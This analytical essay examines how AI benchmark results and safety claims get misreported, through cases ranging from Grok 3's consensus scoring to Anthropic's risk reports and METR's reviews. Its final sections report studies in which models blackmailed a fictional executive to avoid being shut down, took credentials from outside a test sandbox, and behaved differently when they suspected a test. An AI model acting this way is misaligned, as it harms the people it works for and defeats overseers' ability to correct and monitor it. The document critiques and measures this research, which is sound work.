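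On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the statistical model explains 71% of the variation on average. Some of the rest is noise, and some reflects real specialisation. Anthropic's Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimises more for code. Training for coding because customers want it would produce much the same pattern of scores as training for the coding benchmark.

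This rough calculation assumes that prediction errors have a standard deviation of 10 points and that half the scores are on publicised benchmarks. If all 1,324 scores were independent, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting an inflation of 1.5 points. But scores from the same developer or on the same benchmark tend to miss in the same direction. If they carry only as much information as 100 independent scores, the inflation would have to reach 5.6 points for the same 80% chance, which is more than the lead shown in many launch charts.

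Google DeepMind, which publicises benchmark scores for its own models, funded the work and employs two of its five authors. Outsiders can check the result because the researchers have published their code. They could also artificially inflate some developers' scores and see how large the inflation must be before the test detects it.

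## Cases: capability announcements and benchmark charts

Ho and colleagues searched the whole field for strategic reporting and found no significant evidence of it. A handful of misleading announcements cannot refute that result. People write about the charts that annoy them and seldom about the dull ones, so any collection of cases is a selected sample. A case can show that a particular way of misleading occurs and how far a number moves once somebody supplies the missing fact, but not how often reports mislead in that way.

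### Grok 3: 64 attempts against one

xAI launched Grok 3 in February 2025 with a chart of scores on that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The top scores on the chart were 93.3% for Grok 3 and 90.8% for the smaller Grok 3 mini. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its "high" setting, had 86.6%.

The two sides had not had the same number of attempts. As Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) explains, xAI got its top scores with a method called "cons@64", short for consensus at 64. The model answers each problem 64 times, and its most common answer counts. An OpenAI employee pointed out the mismatch on X. The one-attempt scores came from xAI itself, and they reverse the order:

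| Model | One attempt | Consensus of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | Not shown |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |

Consensus scoring even reverses the order of xAI's own two models. It raised Grok 3's score by 16 points and Grok 3 mini's by about 9, so nobody could work out o3-mini's missing consensus score by adding a fixed number of points.

Consensus can raise a score this much because the right answer only has to appear more often than any single wrong answer, even if most attempts are wrong. Grok 3's two scores would both result if, out of 30 problems, the model always solved 20, never solved two, and solved each of the other eight in 40% of attempts, with its wrong answers scattered over many different numbers. One attempt at each problem would then solve 23.2 problems on average, or 77.3%. In 64 attempts at one of the eight, the right answer would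 appear about 26 times, far more often than any wrong answer. Consensus would therefore solve all eight, for a score of 28 out of 30, or 93.3%.

Customers willing to pay for 64 answers could use this method. Unlike the any-of-five rule in the forty-task example, it doesn't require anyone to recognise the right answer. It works best when answers are short enough to match exactly, as numbers are, and is harder to apply to programs or essays. The chart was misleading because only one side had the extra attempts.

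Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts. This is a weak defence because those charts compared OpenAI's models with each other.

The corrected ranking is also uncertain. The AIME has two papers a year, each with 15 problems. Even across all 30 problems, a score of 86.6% has a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than o3-mini's lead over Grok 3 mini on one-attempt scores.

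*Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reported that xAI's reasoning models had outperformed o3-mini and other rivals, without giving the number of attempts each model made. It did note that the Grok models used a "large but unspecified amount of computation".

xAI's launch table for Grok 4.6, in August 2026, is a counter-example. The blogger behind Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* went looking for cherry-picking and found ten benchmarks, in seven of which the best score belonged to a competitor. For rivals' models, xAI had used the best of the self-reported and publicly available results, so any best-of-N advantage went to the rivals. xAI may still have chosen the ten benchmarks, but a company choosing them to flatter itself would hardly have picked seven that it lost.

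### The o3 that OpenAI tested and the o3 it released

OpenAI previewed its o3 model in December 2024, about four months before releasing it. *Nobody's Perfect OpenAI o3 o4 Reasoning Models Have Some Kinks* quotes OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, as saying on the livestream that "with o3 in aggressive test-time compute settings, we're able to get over 25%" on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems made by Epoch AI. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer.

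When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it and got a score of 10%. Epoch said its result might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, used more computing power, or ran a different set of problems. An earlier version of the benchmark had 180 problems, and the version Epoch used had 290.

The different problem sets probably can't explain the gap on their own. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 were solved. If the larger set kept those 180 problems, solving the same 45 and none of the new ones would still give a score of 15.5%. Chance is a poor explanation too, since the 95% margin of error on Epoch's 10% is about 3.5 points.

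OpenAI attributed the lower score to differences between the released o3 and the version it had demonstrated. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said OpenAI had optimised the released model for speed and real-world use and made it more cost-efficient, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested a pre-release version of o3 on its own benchmark, also found that the public o3 was a different model.

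That may not be the whole explanation, because a similar gap appeared with o3-mini. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, but the model scored 11% in Epoch's own harness. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* quotes Epoch's possible reasons, which were again the harness, the computing power and the problem set. Epoch added that it lacked "full insight" into OpenAI's methods. If elicitation alone can triple a score, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of o3's drop from 25% to 10% came from changes to the model.

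Epoch AI disclosed in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the benchmark's questions, and can see the problems and solutions for all but 50. This does not show that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers, but it does mean that a score on the 50 held-out questions would have been better evidence of o3's ability than a score on the rest.

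Chen's sentence was accurate and qualified, and OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score for o3, close to the one Epoch later measured. Meta advertised its released Llama 4 with the score of a different version, whereas no version of o3 was on sale in December 2024. The o3 number became misleading in April, when OpenAI gave the name "o3" to a product that had not achieved that score. Readers who remembered that o3 had scored 25% then had a false belief about the released model, although nobody had made a new claim. OpenAI could have prevented this by repeating the test on the release version and publishing the result under the same heading as the old one.

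### MAI-DxO: doctors without their books

In June 2025, Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* announced that the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, had far outperformed doctors on difficult cases. It described a test on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The press reduced the result to a simple ratio, as in the headline of Mikhail (2025), *Microsoft claims its AI tool can diagnose complex medical cases*, which described the tool as diagnosing cases "four times more accurately than doctors".

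In the test described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a doctor or an AI system receives two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders medical tests. A language model with access to the full case file reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. A second model grades the final diagnosis against the published one. MAI-DxO makes a single language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who looks for flaws in the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests.

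The 21 doctors who provided the baseline were all generalists, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources. In *AI vs doctors*, a piece on a *BMJ* blog, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected that this took away the textbooks and colleagues doctors rely on. Nori and colleagues had stated the restriction and explained that doctors could otherwise have found the published cases online. The precaution was sensible for an experiment, but it means that "four times" compares the system with doctors working under conditions that no hospital would impose.

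Carvalho and colleagues also considered 21 doctors too few for broad conclusions. That objection is weaker, because the doctors made 764 diagnoses and got 19.9% right, and the best of them reached only 41%. A larger group of generalists under the same rules might have scored somewhat higher or lower, but would hardly have scored four times as high.

The doctors worked only on the 56 newest cases, while the published AI scores cover all 304. Nori and colleagues found that AI systems tended to do better on those 56, so a comparison on the same cases would probably have widened the AI systems' lead.

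The grading could also have been a problem, because the grader was o3, the same model that powered MAI-DxO in the main results. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 56 of the system's diagnoses and 56 of the doctors', and disagreed with o3 on five of the 112. In four of those five, they thought o3 had been too strict.

A less obvious problem is that MAI-DxO had several settings, and its best accuracy and its lowest cost came from different ones.

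| | Correct diagnoses | Average estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO without a budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* says that MAI-DxO is better and much cheaper than doctors, and then that it got 85% of cases right. Each claim is true of some version of MAI-DxO, but no single version was both cheaper than the doctors and right in 85% of cases. The version that scored 85.5% cost 2.4 times as much as the doctors. The version with a budget was 19% cheaper than the doctors and about four times as accurate.

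The second row of the table shows that OpenAI's o3 alone, with a simple prompt, was already 59 points ahead of the doctors. Microsoft's software added between 1 and 7 points of accuracy, and its clearer achievement was cutting the cost of tests.

Microsoft supplied much of the missing baseline in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO, now running on newer models, diagnosed 83% of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases correctly. Generalists got 22% without references and 36% when they could use textbooks and internet searches, according to Park (2026), in *의사보다 낫네* ("Better than a doctor"), a Korean news report. Access to references reduced the gap between doctors and MAI-DxO from 61 points to 47, a little under a quarter, and reduced the ratio between their scores proportionally more, from 3.8 to 2.3.

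This calculation assumes that the two groups of doctors were equally able and had equally hard cases. The 36% could also be too high, since a doctor with a search engine may find the published case, unless the researchers prevented it. Comparing the 2025 study with the 2026 one is even less reliable. The best results in 2026 came from OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 instead of o3, so the change from 85.5% to 83% doesn't mean that the same system got worse.

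The baseline also leaves out the specialists and teams of doctors who usually handle cases this difficult, as Syzov (2026) points out in a Ukrainian report, *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. Nori and colleagues had already asked in 2025 whether such a system should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital. The answer depends on the use. The right baseline is the generalist in a remote clinic that has only one, and a specialist for a patient whose doctor would refer them to one.

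MAI-DxO had a smaller advantage on more ordinary cases. On cases from American emergency admissions, it scored 80% and doctors scored 47%, a ratio of 1.7. News reports of the study gave quite different ratios. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) compared the tool with the doctors with references, and its summary describes the tool as "more than twice as accurate" on complex cases. The subheading of Park's report describes it as 3.7 times as accurate in rare diseases and emergencies. That ratio comes from the comparison with the doctors without references, and it does not apply to the emergency cases.

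Neither study establishes how well MAI-DxO would perform in a clinic. All the patients in the 2025 test had a serious or puzzling illness, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose healthy people with a disease. Microsoft has since begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

### Four launches in a week

Around the beginning of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI released models within a week of each other and published scores on DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4%, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.7% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 67.4%. Someone who read only these numbers would think that, of the four, Meta had the best coding model and Anthropic the worst.

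Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, explains why the scores cannot be used to rank the models. In a test of agents, the harness determines how much the model can remember and what happens when something crashes. Each company ran its own model in a set-up that it only partly disclosed. Marie cites an earlier case where researchers raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 percentage points by changing only the harness. The four DeepSWE scores span 8 points, so differences in harness could account for the entire gap.

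Even if every model were run in the same harness, the top three would be hard to separate, because their scores are within 1.7 points of each other. Each model would have to attempt about 5,000 independent tasks to get a margin of error that small, and agentic coding benchmarks usually have far fewer.

The comparison tables in the announcements also looked like the results of single experiments, but the companies had assembled each one from several sources. Google took its competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard and most of their other scores from the competitors themselves. Meta combined its own tests with leaderboards and rivals' announcements. Marie infers that OpenAI did something similar, because its table for GPT-6 Astra repeats a series of scores from Anthropic's table.

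Copying a score is often fairer than testing a rival's model in an unfamiliar harness. But it can make one measurement look like two. Google's table and Anthropic's both give Claude Opus 5 a score of 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. This looks like independent confirmation, but Google took the figure from Anthropic's announcement. Meta's table has a different figure, and on another benchmark the companies disagree far more:

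| Benchmark | Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Meta's figures make Opus 5 look worse on one benchmark and nearly twice as good on the other. Different test set-ups are a more likely explanation than a consistent effort to make rivals look weak. On AutomationBench, Opus 5 beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in both companies' tables, by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. Readers can therefore trust the order of models within one table, if the same people tested them all, somewhat more than a comparison of scores from different tables.

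Google and Meta explained where their comparison scores came from, but on separate methodology pages, so readers of the chart had to open another document to learn that no head-to-head test had taken place. Marie's main complaint is about unequal effort. A company can test its new model with the latest harness and the highest reasoning setting, then compare it with an older result for the competitor or one from a less generous setup. Every number in the table can then be true and sourced, even though the table doesn't support the ranking it suggests.

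### Results that outsiders cannot repeat

An outsider with enough money could at least check the DeepSWE scores by running all four models in one harness, but some results can't be checked this way. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card for these two earlier Claude models with older Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to the analysis, outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depended on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods, and others on very large computing budgets or on settings that customers could not select.

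When Simula published its analysis, outsiders could not repeat any of the tests because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down both models for all users.

An irreproducible result can still be correct. The larger danger is that readers treat it like the reproducible scores beside it, when the only evidence for it is the developer's word. Simula found the same practice in the cards from OpenAI and Google. It also found that Anthropic disclosed more than they did about competitors' results and about contamination (test material in the training data). But Anthropic had stopped publishing some of the details about contamination that it used to give. Its new card therefore looks relatively open compared with other companies' cards, but less open about contamination than its own earlier ones.

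Simula also criticised a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. An outside tester who gets a lower score than Anthropic did cannot tell whether the cause is a worse harness, an inflated original score or the safeguard. The tester may also publish the low score in good faith as a measure of the model's ability. The o3 case was similar, except that the o3 tests revealed a difference that OpenAI then explained. Anthropic could have prevented the confusion by stating that the safeguard existed and marking the answers it had affected, without revealing how it works.

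### Mistakes that look like selection

A chart can mislead because of carelessness as well as a deliberate choice of favourable numbers. In July 2026 people disputed a chart of results for Claude Opus 5, and one critic blamed over-reliance on Claude rather than hype. According to this critic, staff trusted a model's work that they should have checked.

None of the scores in Grok 3's chart were false, so correcting a score would not have fixed it. xAI would have had to add o3-mini's consensus score or remove its own.

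We can infer little about why a mistake happened from who benefits. The subheading that applied the 3.7 ratio to emergencies made Microsoft look better, but a Korean news site had no obvious reason to favour Microsoft. A series of mistakes is more informative. If honest mistakes were as likely to hurt a developer as to help it, five in a row would all help it only about 3% of the time.

Even if the recorded errors mostly favoured the developer's own model, that would not prove intent. Staff who see a disappointing score for their model will probably check it again, and may find a bug or a mislabelled bar. They have less reason to check a pleasing score, so flattering errors survive more often than unflattering ones, even if nobody intends it.

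## Cases: safety claims and risk reports

Re-checking only unwelcome results can distort a safety report as easily as a benchmark chart. In early 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could soon do a junior researcher's job. It then followed up with the five whose answers implied the most risk.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (R&D) in any field, because it could not yet replace the company's own entry-level researchers. The model already scored too high on most of the usual autonomy tests for them to rule anything out, so the argument relied mainly on a survey of staff. Anthropic summarized their answers in one sentence: "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as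 defined."

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined this argument in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026 after METR had seen the survey questions and other private material. The survey's main question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer and five did not. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that some had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, while others rated the model lower after reflection.

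One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted them among those who did not believe the model met the threshold. METR called the resulting sentence "not accurate" and proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

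The last part of that wording matters more than the missing answer, because "below 50%" was the lowest probability anyone could choose. An employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. If all 16 had put it at 40%, Anthropic could have published the same sentence, even though a 40% chance is not very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

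Following up only the worrying answers is also a problem, even if the conversations are fair. Suppose three of 16 people think a model meets the threshold, but one of them misreads the question and answers no. Two of the other 13 misread it and answer yes, so the survey shows four yeses. Following up with those four corrects the two mistaken yeses but leaves the total at two, one below the true figure, because nobody checked the people who answered no. METR treated this as a minor issue in Anthropic's case. The summaries it received gave no reason to think anyone had put strong pressure on the five.

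The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff read in the questionnaire that it was a main input to deciding whether the model required a higher safety level, and the main question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The risk report also left out "modest" from its description of the improved tools. That made the result sound slightly stronger, since staff had not judged what the model could do with major improvements.

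METR doubted that people can judge AI's effect on their work at all. In its own 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, although the tools had slowed them down by 19%. If respondents to Anthropic's survey had overrated AI in the same way, the survey would have exaggerated the risk. The trial is therefore a reason to distrust the survey, but not to assume that the true risk was higher.

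The system card for Opus 4.6 had disclosed the five initial answers, so a reader could have found them by comparing two long documents. But the sentence that most readers of the risk report would remember included neither the missing answer nor the 50% floor.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A misleading summary can therefore accompany a correct conclusion, so checking whether the model turned out to be safe would not have exposed the problem with the survey.

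In the updated summary of its review, METR reports no issues with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but a footnote explains that this assumes Anthropic will revise its sentence about the survey. Someone who quotes the summary without the footnote would credit Anthropic with a correction it had not yet made when METR wrote the review.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran every experiment while people only chose the direction of research. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

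Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for faster AI progress, which Cotra (2026) paraphrases in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company has crossed it when it sees, or expects to see, its models improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much, provided that automation by AI is a plausible cause.

The private version of the August report was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two, with the comment that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

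Readers of the public report could not tell whether the speedup was 1.97 times or 1.2 times. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated Anthropic's claim unchanged, reporting that the company did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such measurement. METR later put a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 on a similar estimate. If the 1.97 were equally uncertain, with errors as likely in either direction, there would be about a 46% chance that the true value was above 2, so "Not yet by a factor of 2" gives a definite no when the odds would be close to even.

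Anthropic had some grounds for its wording. Its central estimate was below two, and the private report described this estimate as more likely too high than too low, which would lower the 46%. The policy also uses the number two, so it was natural to report which side of it the estimate fell on. But the policy covers expected as well as observed progress. A company whose estimate is just under two, and whose models are taking over more of its research, has to explain why it does not expect to pass two soon.

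METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible, because a company needs an early warning while the risk is still low. The public sentence was therefore more likely to mislead readers about how soon to expect further precautions from Anthropic than about the danger in July. Cotra notes that in early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

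### Twice as fast, give or take

METR published its own estimate on the same day as its review. METR staff spent eleven weeks going through Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

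"Twice as fast" is a fair summary of that judgement, but it should be reported with several other numbers. Most of those below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

| Speed relative to the earlier rate | What the figure describes |
|---|---|
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement, based partly on unpublished evidence |
| 1.3 to 3 | Values that would not have surprised METR |
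| 1.9 | Growth of a benchmark index since October 2025 |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | Estimates from the index under other analysis choices |
| 1.4 | The estimate when the index includes all developers' models |

The index is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score for each model, much as Ho and colleagues did. The confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in each model's score but, as Brinsa points out, not for the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

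The assumption has such a large effect because capability has no natural unit. Suppose an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 129 in the next. The second gain is 1.9 times the first. But if each point above 110 represents only 60% as much real progress as a point below it, the second gain is worth 11.4 of the old points, and the ratio falls to 1.14. Both versions of the index rank the models in the same order, so we can't tell from the ranking which version is right.

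The result also depends on which models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when it introduced its larger Mythos models, with no lasting change in pace. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation harder to defend and raises the estimate from the 1.7 in an earlier system card to 1.9. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by a pseudonymous reader, redraws METR's graph and finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the points quite well. Outsiders can't test the unreleased models to settle the matter, and METR didn't test them either, but used scores that Anthropic supplied.

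METR offers two possible reasons why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Brinsa says that a slow baseline period for Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later acceleration look larger than it is.

Some careful readers misdescribed the numbers when they repeated them. Mowshowitz labels the range of 1.3 to 3 a "CI", the usual abbreviation for a confidence interval, although the range is METR's judgement and was not calculated from the data. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, describes the comparison period as the previous 12 months, but it was about 19 months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the 1.1, the 2.9 and the 1.4 in a two-minute article, so even a short article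 has room for them.

How fast Anthropic is progressing can also be confused with how much of that speed is due to AI. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast that relies on METR's estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale gives that figure, since 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. Anthropic's August sentence, as Benzinga reported it, compared the company's work with how fast it would go without AI. On that comparison, "not yet by a factor of 2" could be right even if models were improving twice as fast as before.

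Anthropic's employees gave a much larger estimate in informal Slack polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence. The polls also didn't measure how much faster AI progress became, since a researcher who writes code faster still has to wait for experiments to run. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that even a fourfold speed-up of researchers' labour would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. A headline saying "AI makes Anthropic's researchers 12 times faster" would be a fair report of the polls but would give most readers a badly inflated idea of how fast the models are improving.

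### What the redactions removed

Readers cannot check METR's judgement of "about twice" against the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had the greatest influence on METR's conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research.

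Anthropic's reason is plausible. A description of how one company doubled its pace could help others do the same, which would worry people who already think AI is advancing too fast. But the same details are commercially valuable, so a company that cared only about profit would redact them too.

Anthropic's redactions left the benchmark index in place, so outsiders can redraw the graph and dispute its slope. But they can't check the claim that AI is responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. The claim matters because the threshold in Anthropic's policy depends on the cause of the acceleration as well as its size. Mowshowitz adds that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is also missing, even though METR's statement that it saw no clear bottleneck is one of the most alarming findings in the assessment.

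METR's terms let it reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that hidden information exists, unlike the investors in Dye's model, but they don't know what it would show. Mowshowitz thinks METR is hinting at a stronger case than the public one, but METR warns that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may not have settled the question even for people who saw it.

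### Blackmail in 96 runs out of 100

Missing context can also make a model look more dangerous than the evidence warrants. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of whether AI agents would harm the company they worked for if it threatened to replace them or changed its own goals. In the best-known scenario, a model managing email at a fictional firm reads that an executive called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

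The researchers deliberately closed off the model's other ways of reaching its goal, so that it had to choose between failing and doing harm. They said so in the paper, and added that the people and companies were fictional and that they knew of no such behaviour in real use. They also warned that placing so many important clues side by side might have made blackmail an unusually obvious option.

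That month, *Fortune* reported in a headline that leading models showed an "up to 96% blackmail rate" when their goals or existence were threatened. The headline mentions the threat but omits that researchers had invented it and had removed the alternatives to blackmail. The "up to" figure is also the highest of the results.

The 96% blackmail rate comes from 100 repetitions of one story. The usual 95% interval runs from about 90% to 98%, but it applies only to further runs of the same story, not to a story with a different executive, a different secret or a third option. To estimate how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use, we would multiply the 96% by how often such a situation arises. If it arose once in ten million sessions, the result would be about one case of blackmail in ten million sessions. Nobody has measured that frequency, and measuring it was not an aim of the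 study.

Anthropic tested 16 models, but the chart near the top of the paper showed only the five with the rates above, all 79% or higher. Further down, the paper reported that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario, and that in an adapted version they used blackmail in 9% and 1% of runs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so in 12% of runs of an adapted version. These results are harder to compare because the scenarios differed, which is a fair reason to keep them out of the main chart. But someone who saw only the five bars would think that all leading models behaved similarly.

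The following month, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised this kind of research more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers did not intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. Some of the ape researchers had read too much into striking anecdotes. Nim, the chimpanzee of the title, appeared to form sentences, but recordings later showed that he was often copying his trainers' signs. Summerfield and colleagues argued that researchers studying scheming likewise attribute human traits too readily, rely on anecdotes and lack a clear theory of what they are testing.

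Part of this criticism does not apply to the blackmail study, which reports counts over 100 runs instead of one memorable transcript. Anthropic also released the code so that others could repeat the test. In a control with neither the threat of replacement nor the conflict of goals, the models did their ordinary work and blackmailed nobody. The blackmail therefore depended on the pressure in the scenario, and finding a secret was not enough to cause it.

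The control does not resolve the complaint about human traits. A model might blackmail Kyle because it is pursuing a goal, or because it was trained on many stories in which a threatened machine fights back and is continuing this one the same way. The distinction matters for prediction, even if it would matter little to a real blackmail victim, as defenders of such tests can reply. A model that is completing a familiar plot might behave quite differently in a situation that doesn't resemble one.

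Contrived tests can show what might fail, as when engineers crash cars into concrete blocks, but they don't measure how often failures happen in ordinary use. The blackmail study is good evidence that several companies' safety training did not prevent serious misconduct under pressure. A headline that presents the 96% figure as a general tendency of the model is misleading.

### A low rate from a model that suspects a test

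To find out whether Claude Opus 4 believed the scenario, Anthropic's researchers also told it to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test. A headline that left out the artificial set-up made the model look worse than the study could show. But an average over both kinds of run would understate how often the model blackmailed when it said the situation was real.

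This is why a low rate of bad behaviour needs a figure for evaluation awareness beside it. If a model suspects a test in a share a of the runs, the published rate is

published rate = a × (rate when suspicious) + (1−a) × (rate when not suspicious)

The reader wants the last rate, which is usually closer to real use, and can't work it out from the published rate alone.

Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 contains a result of this kind. Testers placed the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a program can reach. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. Anthropic also disclosed that Mythos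 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and that this made its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Suppose, as the worst case, that the model never broke out when it suspected a test. All the failures would then come from the remaining runs:

| Share of runs in which the model suspects a test | Rate in the other runs, worst case |
|---|---|
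| 0% | 3.1% |
| 50% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 96% | 78% |

The last row uses a figure from the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In the institute's test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The resulting 78% is not an estimate of how often the model would break out of a real sandbox, because the 96% comes from a different test and considering a possibility is weaker than believing it. If suspicion made no difference to the model's behaviour, the rate would be 3.1% in every row. The range across the rows is wide, so the 3.1% establishes little on its own.

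Suspicion of being tested also makes comparisons between models less reliable. The fall from 39% to 3.1% probably reflects some real improvement. Suspicion could explain all of it only if Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in at least 92% of runs, never misbehaved in those, and otherwise misbehaved as often as a Mythos 5 that never suspected a test. The 0.2-point lead over Opus 5.5 is much less reliable. If Opus 5.5 suspected a test in 30% of runs and Mythos 5.2 in 60%, and neither misbehaved when suspicious, their rates in the other runs would be 4.7% and 7.8%, reversing the order.

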